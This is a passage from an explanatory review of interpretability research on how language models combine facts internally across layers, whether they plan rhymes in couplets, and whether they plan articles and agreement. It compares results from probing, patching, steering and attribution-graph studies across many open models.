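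The table gives the average layer at which each step first appeared in LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

| Step | When the model was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at the end of the first fact | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Important information moves to the last word | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Answer readable at the last word | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model answered correctly, the steps came in a sensible order, but when it answered incorrectly, information tended to leave the first position before the bridge entity was readable there. This pattern was less clear in the other models. Compared with correct answers, the bridge entity appeared more than one layer later in failures in only three of the six models, and slightly earlier in two.

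To test the explanation, Biran and colleagues took the vector from a later layer, put it back into the same position at an earlier layer, and let the forward pass continue from there. If the model had identified Lennon too late, it could now go through the earlier layers again with Lennon already in place. This "back-patching" produced the right answer in 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and position.

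This probably overstates how many failures come from lateness. The researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. With that many attempts, a few correct answers might occur by luck, especially when only a few answers are plausible. The researchers also had no way to choose the right pair in advance. Still, the models often contained the information needed to answer but didn't use it in time.

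Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran a more controlled version of this test. Shi gave models a two-hop question and replaced the vector at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity with the model's own representation of that entity, taken from a neutral sentence. Without the replacement, the models answered 3 to 6 per cent of the questions correctly. With the entity inserted in the early to middle layers (2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B), they answered 20 to 26 per cent correctly, not far below the 22 to 34 per cent when the question named the entity. Inserting it in late layers didn't help, as we would expect if the second lookup has to start by a certain depth.

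Longer chains should need deeper networks. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on questions with two, three or four hops. The models could learn all of them, but the number of layers they needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. For long chains, a shortage of training data may therefore limit models before depth does.

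### Circuits in open models

Several groups have found sequences like the one from Dallas to Austin in open models. Hanna and Ameisen say that the multi-hop circuits in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, resemble Claude's. *ACE* (2025) describes chains of neurons in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B in which neurons for the unstated entity activate neurons for later facts.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) examined 100 two-hop questions in GPT-2 Large, an older and much smaller model. In layers 0 to 10, where the model probably retrieves the first fact, MLPs mattered most. MLPs also mattered around layers 17 to 22, where it may combine the facts. This fits the order that Biran and colleagues found, though the measurements show only which layers mattered, not what they computed.

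*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that, in many cases, researchers could read the final answer from Llama 3's activity before they could read the first bridge entity. This happened more often with longer chains, the opposite of what we would expect if the model worked through the facts one at a time.

But an entity may be present in the model's activity even when researchers can't read it there. In LLaMA 3 8B, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the end of the first fact for only 46 per cent of the questions the model got right. If decoding methods often miss the bridge entity or detect it late, the answer will sometimes seem to come first. The inversion is a good reason to doubt that models reach every correct answer by working through the facts in order, but it doesn't rule out sequences like Claude's.

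Shortcuts are another possible explanation. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that, on two standard sets of multi-hop questions, when models answered correctly, their answers consistently depended directly on the first entity. Such direct routes may account for many right answers to ordinary questions about real people and places, in which case a high score would exaggerate how well the model combines facts.

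### The two-hop curse

The Nadia test combined an invented fact with a real one. When Balesni and colleagues invented both facts, the models could no longer combine them. The researchers wrote 693 pairs of facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data included a question combining both facts, along with its answer, so that models could learn how to answer such questions. For the other 243, the training data included only the two facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the combined question for testing.

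Researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o. All four learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but without written reasoning their accuracy was no better than chance. The researchers could check answer probabilities only in the two open models, which assigned the right answer about the same probability as a random answer from the same test. This failure is known as the two-hop curse.

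If facts were spread evenly through the layers, about half of the pairs would be in a usable order by chance, so bad ordering alone would leave accuracy at about 50 per cent rather than zero. To test whether ordering was the problem, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the first facts using only layers 0 to 12 and on the second facts using only layers 12 to 24. The model still couldn't combine them. Neither could models trained to represent the bridge entity in the middle of the network. Models could combine invented facts to some extent if the two had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt.

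Balesni and colleagues suspect that the internal representation a model uses to output a name may not also work as the input for looking up another fact. For example, when a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but to find Hay's birthplace, it needs Hay as the input to a second lookup.

Experiments on small transformers show how this could happen. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on facts about arbitrary symbols, using a design from Wang and colleagues (2024). The facts were split into two groups, A and B. The model learned every individual fact in both groups, but its two-hop training questions used only facts from group A.

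At first, the model memorised these questions. It began to answer new combinations of A facts only after much more training, and it eventually got them all right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Wang and colleagues had also found that two-hop circuits can emerge this way, but Balesni and colleagues describe those circuits as brittle because they don't extend to facts outside the two-hop training. Zhang and colleagues narrowed down where the failure occurs, finding that their model also learned to combine a B fact followed by an A fact but never learned to use a B fact as the second step.

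Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can answer a single-fact question by looking up the fact in its lower layers, so its upper layers learn only to pass the result to the output. A two-hop question also requires a lookup in the upper layers. Those layers learned to look up A facts from the two-hop questions in training, but they never learned to look up B facts. In effect, the model has to learn a fact twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers. When they trained the upper layers on the missing facts in the form of internal representations, the model became much better at the combinations it had been getting wrong.

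This also fits the difference between Hay and Scala. Hay's birthplace never served as a second step in training on the 243 test pairs, but facts about Scala's creator may well have been a second step somewhere in Llama's training text. It is unclear how well an explanation from an eight-layer model applies to large models, because their training data presents facts in far more varied contexts.

Shi's results support the idea that the form of the bridge entity matters. The study edited facts in models, for instance changing a person's citizenship to Japanese, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. Fine-tuned models produced the new fact 97 to 100 per cent of the time but correctly answered only about 30 per cent of the 213 combined questions. In 25 to 56 per cent of their errors, they gave the bridge entity, which in this example would be Japan, instead of the final answer.

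Shi then trained the models to represent the new country the same way they do when they process its name, at the point where the second lookup uses it. The table shows accuracy on the 213 questions. "Original facts" refers to the same chains before any editing.

| Model | Original facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning in the form the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
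| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

These models could evidently look up the second fact as long as the first lookup produced the bridge entity in a usable form. They also combined these facts more often than those learned in ordinary training, so some everyday failures may have the same cause. However, Shi used second facts that the models already knew, so the fix doesn't show that a model can combine two new facts.

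### Current scores without written reasoning

The October 2026 test mentioned earlier comes from *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026). They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, with questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?". They excluded chains in which Wikidata directly linked any two non-adjacent entities, and tested each model only on chains whose individual facts it could recall. Excluding those chains guards against shortcuts less well than using an invented person, because other text can still connect the entities. Wikidata may not link Jaws directly to 1946, the year Steven Spielberg was born, but many biographies of him mention both.

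With reasoning switched off, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more hops. If the best model made each connection 64 per cent of the time, it would get about 26 per cent of four-hop questions right, because those need three connections. Accuracy therefore falls faster than it would with a fixed error rate, as we might expect if the models had too few layers to make all the connections.

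The same models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues replaced every real name with an invented one, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and added 16 distracting chains. Every model answered all the two-hop questions and at least 94 per cent of the three-hop questions correctly. At six hops, the best model still answered 29 per cent correctly. The models can therefore follow a short chain in a single forward pass, and their main difficulty seems to be retrieving the facts from memory at the right point.

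Models can struggle to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. Detkov and colleagues gave models a list of connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they named a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Unlike a Wikidata chain, which has only one next step, the network has several branches, and the model has to rule out the direct neighbours.

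Smaller models often fail to chain even two facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with prompts that gave three people's birth years and said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33 per cent of the time. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of text, were right only about 50 per cent of the time, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

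The unevenness counts against a fully general ability to combine facts, which would let a model combine nearly any two facts it knew, whatever they were about and however it had learned them. In practice, success depends on where the model stores each fact and in what form. Balesni and colleagues also note earlier findings that performance varied greatly between subject areas. But Llama could answer questions about Nadia's favourite language, so the models aren't just looking up stored combinations. They seem to have a reusable way of combining facts that works with only some of what they know. A high score on countries, say, would then be weak evidence of how well the same model does with birth years or programming languages.

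OpenAI's commercial model GPT-6 Astra may do better. In a LessWrong post, Subramani informally compared it with the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, using 24 home-made questions and instructing both models to answer immediately. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five hops, compared with two or three for Sol.

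Four of the questions extend the same chain. The shortest starts from Belgrade and requires the model to identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number. Each longer version adds a step at the beginning.

| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital city down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
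| The same, with the river identified from Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm identified as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The percentages come from asking each question 20 or 50 times, so they measure how consistently the models answer a few questions, not how many different facts they can combine. The gap between 70 and 62 per cent could easily be chance. Subramani didn't report testing each fact separately, so Sol may have failed some questions because it didn't know one of the facts. Still, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions. Subramani made up many of them, so Astra probably hadn't memorised the answers.

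A change in design may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. A fact stored too early in the network to be used on the first run would be available again on the next. Zhang and colleagues looped their small model by making its top four layers share weights with its bottom four, and it could then combine facts from both groups in any order.

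OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that the reports had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the technique. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes Astra's performance to its greater general intelligence, not to looping. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model could have the same effect. Because Astra is closed, outside researchers can't remove the loop to test how much of the improvement depends on it.

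## Whether other models plan their rhymes

Claude 3.5 Haiku had possible end words for the second line of its couplet active at the newline before that line, and it wrote the line to suit them. Haiku's weights are not public, so four groups have tested couplets on open models. Their conclusions range from one small model improvising its rhymes to rhyme planning being a universal mechanism.

Most of the models keep track of the sound that the next line has to match, and the research groups disagree partly because they differ on whether that counts as planning. There is much less evidence that any of these models chooses a particular word in advance and builds the line around it, as Haiku did.

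### A sound to match and a word to aim for

Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright". A model that improvises would choose a word ending in "-ight" only when the second line is nearly over. A model that plans could choose "night" before starting the second line and then write a line that ends with it, such as "and lay awake for half the night".

Remembering the rhyme sound takes very little computation, because the sound is already in the last word of the first line and the model can look it up through attention at any point. Remembering it determines only what the ending of the next line must match.

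Choosing a word adds information that the text doesn't yet contain. A model that has chosen "night" has ruled out "light", "bite" and "kite", and the rest of the line has to fit the meaning of "night". Haiku's line used a comparison that fit "rabbit", and the sound of "grab it" alone would have given no reason for that comparison.

An experiment can change a model's rhyme without showing that the model plans. Suppose researchers alter a model's activity at "fright" to resemble its activity at "fear", and the next line then ends in "appear". They have more or less changed the last word of the first line, so any model that can rhyme should respond, whether or not it plans. To demonstrate the kind of planning seen in Haiku, they would need to show that the model represented a particular rhyming word before reaching it, or that it wrote the words leading up to the new ending to suit it.

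### Improvisation in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set the strictest criterion of the four groups. They used features from a sparse autoencoder, a close relative of the transcoder that learns to reconstruct a layer's output from a small number of active features. To count as part of a plan for a later word, a feature has to meet two conditions:

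1. **Future-token encoding.** The later word is among the tokens that the feature promotes most, according to the logit lens.
2. **Precursor influence.** When the researchers suppress the feature early and let the model continue, the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later word changes, and the later word disappears from the text.

If a feature promotes the word but affects the output only immediately before the word appears, they classify the case as improvisation. They don't classify cases where the word is already in the prompt or where suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

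They gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, nearly the same prompt that Anthropic had given Haiku. The model followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The researchers checked for planning at each step of the line and found no features that met both conditions.

Nainani and colleagues then examined the roughly 26,000 features behind the word "habit". One group was active on fragments of sound such as "/t/" and "/et/", and another on expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". The features that promoted "habit" itself affected the output only at the last step. The researchers therefore suggest, as a working hypothesis, that sound and theme combine late to select the rhyme. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find much the same mechanism in Haiku.

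The line also looks improvised, since "crunchy" suits a carrot much better than a habit. But this is one couplet from one small model, and the features examined account for only part of the prediction (the researchers required at least 60 per cent), so the rest could contain a plan. The criterion would also miss a plan based only on sound. A feature for "words that rhyme with grab it" would not count, however early it acted, unless it also promoted "habit" in particular.

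### Changing the rhyme in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a looser criterion and a much simpler method, which let them test far more models. They studied 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They counted planning as successful only if an early representation affected the final word and the words in between made that word more likely. The representation could concern a whole rhyme family, such as all words that rhyme with "light".

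They chose ten rhyme families and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of the lines to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. The vector for switching a model from one family to another is

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

where the averages come from the same layer and the same position in each line. They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and let the model write the second line as usual. For each model they used the layer and position that worked best.

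The vector changed the rhyme in every model. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, and only the models worst at rhyming did substantially worse. The words before the rhyme often changed too. For example, Gemma2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

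The phrase "bathed in a golden" clearly leads up to "light". To measure this effect across thousands of lines, Maar and colleagues devised what they call a regeneration test:

1. The model writes a second line in the normal way.
2. The researchers delete the first line, so there is no longer anything to rhyme with.
3. They also delete the last word of the second line.
4. The model fills in the missing word, and they record whether it belongs to the original rhyme family.

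If a model chose the earlier words in a line without regard to the rhyme, those words should point to the right rhyme family no more often than to any other. In all 23 models, they pointed to the right family more often than the average for the other families. Lines written under steering pointed to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines pointed to the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as one billion weights.

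The evidence is broad, but it supports a fairly modest kind of planning. Predicting the rhyme better than chance shows that the earlier words carry some information about it, which could come partly from the subject of the poem. For example, a first line that ends in "night" makes "light" and "bright" more likely because of their meaning, even without the rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because the first line stays the same, but a vector computed from lines that end in "night" and "light" may carry some of their subject matter as well as their sound.

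The test also doesn't show how far ahead the model plans. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. In four couplets, they left the model unsteered but gave these heads the outputs they would have had under steering. This reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of the shift towards the steered continuation. The heads usually made a significant difference only near the end of the line, where, for instance, steering replaced "enduring every trick" with "enduring sun and rain". A model that retrieves the rhyme sound with three words to go, and then produces a common phrase with the right ending, would do well on the regeneration test without having planned the whole line.

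In a smaller experiment, Maar and colleagues tested whether models plan for a particular word by trying to steer two models to end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. The two words rhyme, so a vector that carried only the sound could not favour either one. They report results for only one first line, where steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. These effects were smaller than those for whole rhyme families. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models, so their claim of universality is best read as a claim about sounds.

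### A late lookup in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen studied some of the same models and were much less convinced that they plan their rhymes. They tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, against the strict standard of forward and backward planning. A larger Qwen-3 model wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, so the tested models were unlikely to have memorised the couplets. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", are counted.

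To find out how the models did this, the researchers made attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one, the 14B model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models typically worked as follows:

1. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan.
2. About halfway through or later, features that respond to the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
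3. These features make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features that mark the end of a line are active.
4. The rhyme features there, such as "rhymes with -ayed", activate similar features in the second line, and these stay active until the model produces a word that fits.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the parts of this circuit separately. When they strengthened the features that represent the approaching end of the line just after the line began, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed these features, the larger models rhymed less than 20 per cent of the time on couplets they had all rhymed correctly before. Suppressing the end-of-line features in the first line had a similar effect, and the text remained fluent in both cases.

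The circuit explains how a model can rhyme reliably without choosing a word in advance. It is also general in one respect, because it can retrieve any sound the model represents and doesn't depend on having learned particular pairs of lines.

Next, Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning by reversing the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthening those for a new one. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time at best, which is fairly good given that they normally rhymed only about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers count this as forward planning.

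The words before the rhyme changed too, and in the larger models they changed more than they would through random sampling. To test whether the new wording led up to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the rewritten one, then had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the new line to suit the new rhyme, it should have completed that line with the rhyme more often than the original, but it did so about equally often for both.

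The researchers also had the models complete the rewritten lines without steering. The models still produced the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, so it often suited the new wording. They produced it close to 100 per cent of the time with the original lines, but this isn't a fair comparison because the researchers had selected couplets that the models rhymed correctly. Overall, the researchers found no strong backward planning.

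This seems to conflict with the regeneration test, which found that lines lead up to their rhymes in every model, including Qwen-3. But the tests differ in their sensitivity to weak effects. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and turned off the steering, so even a slight hint in the remaining words could raise the result above chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new sound, which could have hidden a slight hint. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them, so their steering may have been too weak to show everything the models can do.

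The simplest explanation for both results is that Qwen-3 models prepare for the rhyme a little, mostly over the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found some direct signs of this in a small minority of the 14B model's couplets, where the graph contained a feature for a particular word before the model wrote it. For example, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". They regard such features as candidates for local planning, which covers a short phrase but not a whole line. The larger models also did slightly better than the smaller ones on the backward planning tests.

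### The newline in Gemma-3-27B

Haiku stored its candidate words at the newline, and injecting "green" worked only there. In the workshop paper *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They distinguish places where researchers can read the future rhyme from places the model draws on to produce it.

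They began with probes that predicted the last word of the second line from the model's activity at different positions. In the largest model of each family, the probes did better at the newline than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the gap grew steadily from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. On ordinary text, similar probes predicted eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the models seem to keep information for rhymes that they don't keep for ordinary prose.

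But the activity at the newline might encode the rhyme only because the newline attends to the word before it. Ma and Rui therefore patched activity between five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain". Each prompt also included the first few words of the second line. In one successful case, the patched model continued "and hoped that" with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", although the first line still ended in "fright".

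The table shows how often four of the models adopted the other prompt's rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly at the newline, and none of the others exceeded 7 per cent. So although Llama-3.1-70B has information about the rhyme at the newline, according to the probes, it gets the rhyme from the word "fright" itself when it writes the line.

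Ma and Rui also patched one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62, just as patching the newline began to work. Patching the newline worked best at layer 33, where 63 per cent of the lines took the new rhyme. The uncertainty is large because they used only five pairs of prompts. The 95 per cent interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. When they repeated the experiment with steering vectors and much more data, steering at the newline in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme 85 to 95 per cent of the time. Steering at the newline still had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

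They traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which attend from the newline to the last word of the first line. To isolate this route, they changed only the activity at the last word and recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline. When they inserted these outputs into an otherwise normal run, 57 per cent of the lines took the new rhyme. That is about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing all the activity at the newline in the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The 90 per cent figure is only a rough estimate because there were so few prompts, but the heads clearly carry much of the information.

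Gemma-3-27B therefore moves the rhyme to the newline, where Haiku also keeps its candidate words. But Ma and Rui counted any word with the right sound as a success, and they didn't test whether the rest of the line led up to it. Five heads that copy the sound "-ear" from one token to the next would explain their results, without the model having chosen a word. The best evidence that the newline holds anything more specific than a sound comes from the "night" and "light" experiment, in which Maar and colleagues steered the same model at the newline and had some success with individual words.

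The newline may also be less essential in Gemma3 27B than it seems to be in Haiku. The model still rhymed and planned well when Maar and colleagues stopped later positions from attending to the newline alone, or to the last word of the first line alone. It failed only when they blocked both, so it can evidently get the rhyme from either place.

### Anthropic's intervention on small models

None of the four groups repeated Anthropic's intervention exactly, but another researcher has come close. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) used features from cross-layer transcoders to suppress one rhyme and inject another in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The intervention had a strong effect at only one position, as in Haiku, and the paper originally presented this as a replication of Haiku's planning site.

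A correction in July 2026 withdrew most of that claim. Adding a feature that promotes "around" had an effect at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, but not at the newline. Adding it at the last token would make "around" just as likely in a model that improvises.

Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) followed this up in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. One experiment injected a word at the newline while the model wrote the whole line, as Anthropic had done with "green". In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of the line instead of the last, and the rhyme at the end didn't change.

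These experiments used features chosen because they promote particular words, so they could have missed a plan that the model represents in another way. Jacopin's last experiment used no features. It replaced all the activity at the newline, in every layer, with activity from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other rhyme, compared with 4 when the activity was left alone. Small models like these evidently don't rely on the newline for the rhyme. Jacopin presents the result as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies and doesn't dispute the finding.

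### How the results fit together

The table compares the evidence for forward and backward planning in the four studies of open models with the evidence for Haiku.

| Study | Models | Sound or specific word | Where the model gets it | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Specific words | Newline | Yes | Yes, in one closely studied couplet |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Tested for a specific word | No early plan found | No | No |
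| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Mainly sound | Last word, and also the newline in two Gemma models | Yes | Some, in all models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Sound, and occasionally a word | End of the first line | Yes, in the larger models | Little |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Sound | Last word, or the newline in Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Not tested |

Much of the disagreement is about what to call planning. A model might look back at "fright" shortly before the end of the line, retrieve "-ight" and finish with "in the night", which is roughly how most of the open models seem to work. Maar and colleagues would probably call this planning, because changing the model's activity at "fright" changes the rhyme and because the last few words lead up to that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen would say the model plans forward but not backward, or at most locally. Ma and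 Rui would say it has no planning site at the newline, and Nainani and colleagues would call it improvisation unless they found an early feature for "night". All four descriptions of the model could be accurate.

A model that can rhyme with a sound researchers have substituted isn't just reciting memorized couplets. But it may need little more than a reliable way to look up rhyming words and a good stock of phrases. Although this mechanism works for many sounds and subjects, it gives no reason to expect the model to work towards a distant goal in other kinds of writing.

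In Haiku, suppressing "rabbit" at the newline changed a word near the start of the line so that the new wording suited "habit". No one has shown the same thing in an open model. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the open models, though, because Anthropic studied a few couplets in great detail, while most of the work on open models used cruder tools and measured averages over many lines. Those methods could easily miss a plan that appears in only some poems, and Anthropic didn't find planned words in every poem it examined.

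Size probably matters, since larger models rhyme better and do slightly better on most of the planning tests. But it can't be the only factor. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme at the newline in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, but Llama-3.1-70B showed no such effect despite being almost eight times as large. Both models that use the newline come from Google's Gemma family, so something in their design or training may encourage it, though Ma and Rui leave open what.

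## Whether models plan outside verse

When writing a rhyming line, it helps to choose the ending first, but most text doesn't require this. If models planned only in couplets, that would tell us little about how they write other text. Researchers have therefore looked for planning in grammar, question answering, programming and written arithmetic. They have found some evidence in all four, but the most convincing cases in text that models write freely cover only a few words.

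### Choosing a noun before its article

The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". "An" is correct only because "accountant" begins with a vowel, so a model that reliably writes "an" here must be using information about the noun before writing it.

Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of this kind, which they generated with Claude 4 Sonnet, checked by hand and rewrote where necessary. Of these, 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". Each prompt began with a completed example to show the model what kind of ending to write. Every Qwen-3 model wrote "a" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, but only the larger models wrote "an" when it was needed. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always wrote "a". The share of "an" cases that the models got right rose steadily through the 4B and 8B models and exceeded 80 per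 cent in the 14B model.

Only the results for "an" are informative, since a model that always wrote "a" would get 77 per cent of the test right. Even a correct "an" doesn't prove that the model has chosen "accountant", because it might just have learned that "an" often follows talk of financial records.

The attribution graphs suggest that features for accountants are already active when the 14B model reaches "is", and that they activate features promoting tokens that start with "acc" as well as features promoting "an". Like Haiku's "rabbit" features, the accountant features seem to be ordinary word features with no special role in planning.

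To test the graphs, the researchers set the features for the upcoming noun to zero in cases where a model had chosen the right article, which lowered the probability of "an". Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the same features by five, which made "an" much more likely. This also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they probably have a similar mechanism but use it less reliably. When these two models failed to write "an", far fewer features for the noun were active than when they succeeded. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help.

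Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". "A" is far more common than "an" in English, so the model tends to write it by default, even when researchers remove the features for "therapist". The planned noun matters mainly when the correct article is "an", so a model can write a great deal of correct English without using such a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the feature for "accountant" directly promotes "an" as well as the noun itself. Combined with a general push towards articles, this would produce the right word without any intermediate step. They changed the noun features again while holding all other features at their normal values, which blocked indirect effects. Setting the noun features to zero now did less damage, and multiplying them hurt performance as often as it helped. Much of the original effect must therefore have passed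 through other features, such as those that promote "an".

In another test, the researchers strengthened the noun features while the models continued short children's stories. The models often produced the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The researchers take this as further evidence against a direct link between noun and article. It also suggests that the mechanism works mainly where the sentence already calls for an article.

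### Verbs, Spanish nouns and Chinese measure words

The model might still treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, and need no plan to produce "an". That explanation is less plausible for "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue "is 1". The model has to do the subtraction before it can choose between "is" and "are".

On 360 problems like this, the 8B and 14B models always wrote "is" when the answer was 1. The 4B model did slightly worse than chance, and the two smallest models failed. However, every model gave the right number when the researchers supplied the correct verb. The small models could work out the answer but didn't use it to choose the verb. Even after the wrong verb, they nearly always gave the right number, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

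The 14B and 32B models reacted differently to a wrong verb. They often changed the number to match it, writing "1" after "is" even when the correct answer was larger. The verb evidently easily overrode whatever answer these models had prepared.

Changing the features for the planned number affected the verb only in the "is" cases. This fits the idea that plans matter most for the less common form, though these cases also had the most planning features. Features for 1, and to a lesser extent 2 and 3, appeared more often than those for larger numbers. The models may represent small numbers differently, or the transcoders may have missed the features for larger ones.

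The Spanish test was much less successful. The models had to complete descriptions such as "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" with "el pulpo" (the octopus), choosing "el" or "la" to match the noun's gender. Recall of the less common "la" rose with model size but never exceeded 60 per cent, and changing the planning features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen think the main reason is that few such features were active, perhaps because Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish. The features they did find responded to the English noun, which has no gender.

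Qwen-3 does much better in Chinese, which requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The researchers used ten sentences with different measure words. When they replaced the features for one upcoming noun with those for another, the measure word changed to match in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, generally more often in larger models. Blocking indirect effects roughly halved the success rate, so some of the effect probably comes from a direct association between a noun and its measure word.

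These results are positive but uneven, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's view that models learn to plan task by task. The plans also span very short distances. To look for longer plans in prose, the researchers took features that promoted particular rhyme words in couplets and strengthened them while models continued children's stories. Sometimes the text led up to the word, as in "had a recurring dream" when they steered the model towards "dream". But even with the 14B model, only about 10 per cent of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and led up to it.

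### Planning the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested whether a model's choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun it will write next, using all 23 models from their rhyme study. They chose 20 nouns, half beginning with a vowel, and wrote questions to elicit each one. They used these questions to compute steering vectors, such as one from "eye" to "heart", and added that vector at a single position near the end of a question whose natural answer was "an eye". In every model, steering made the new noun more common and shifted the choice of article toward the one that fits it.

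Steering often had only a partial effect on the noun. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other produced it much less often than questions that called for it did. Steering worked better on questions that either noun could answer. The researchers suspect that models spread information about the answer over several positions and layers, so changing one place alters only part of it.

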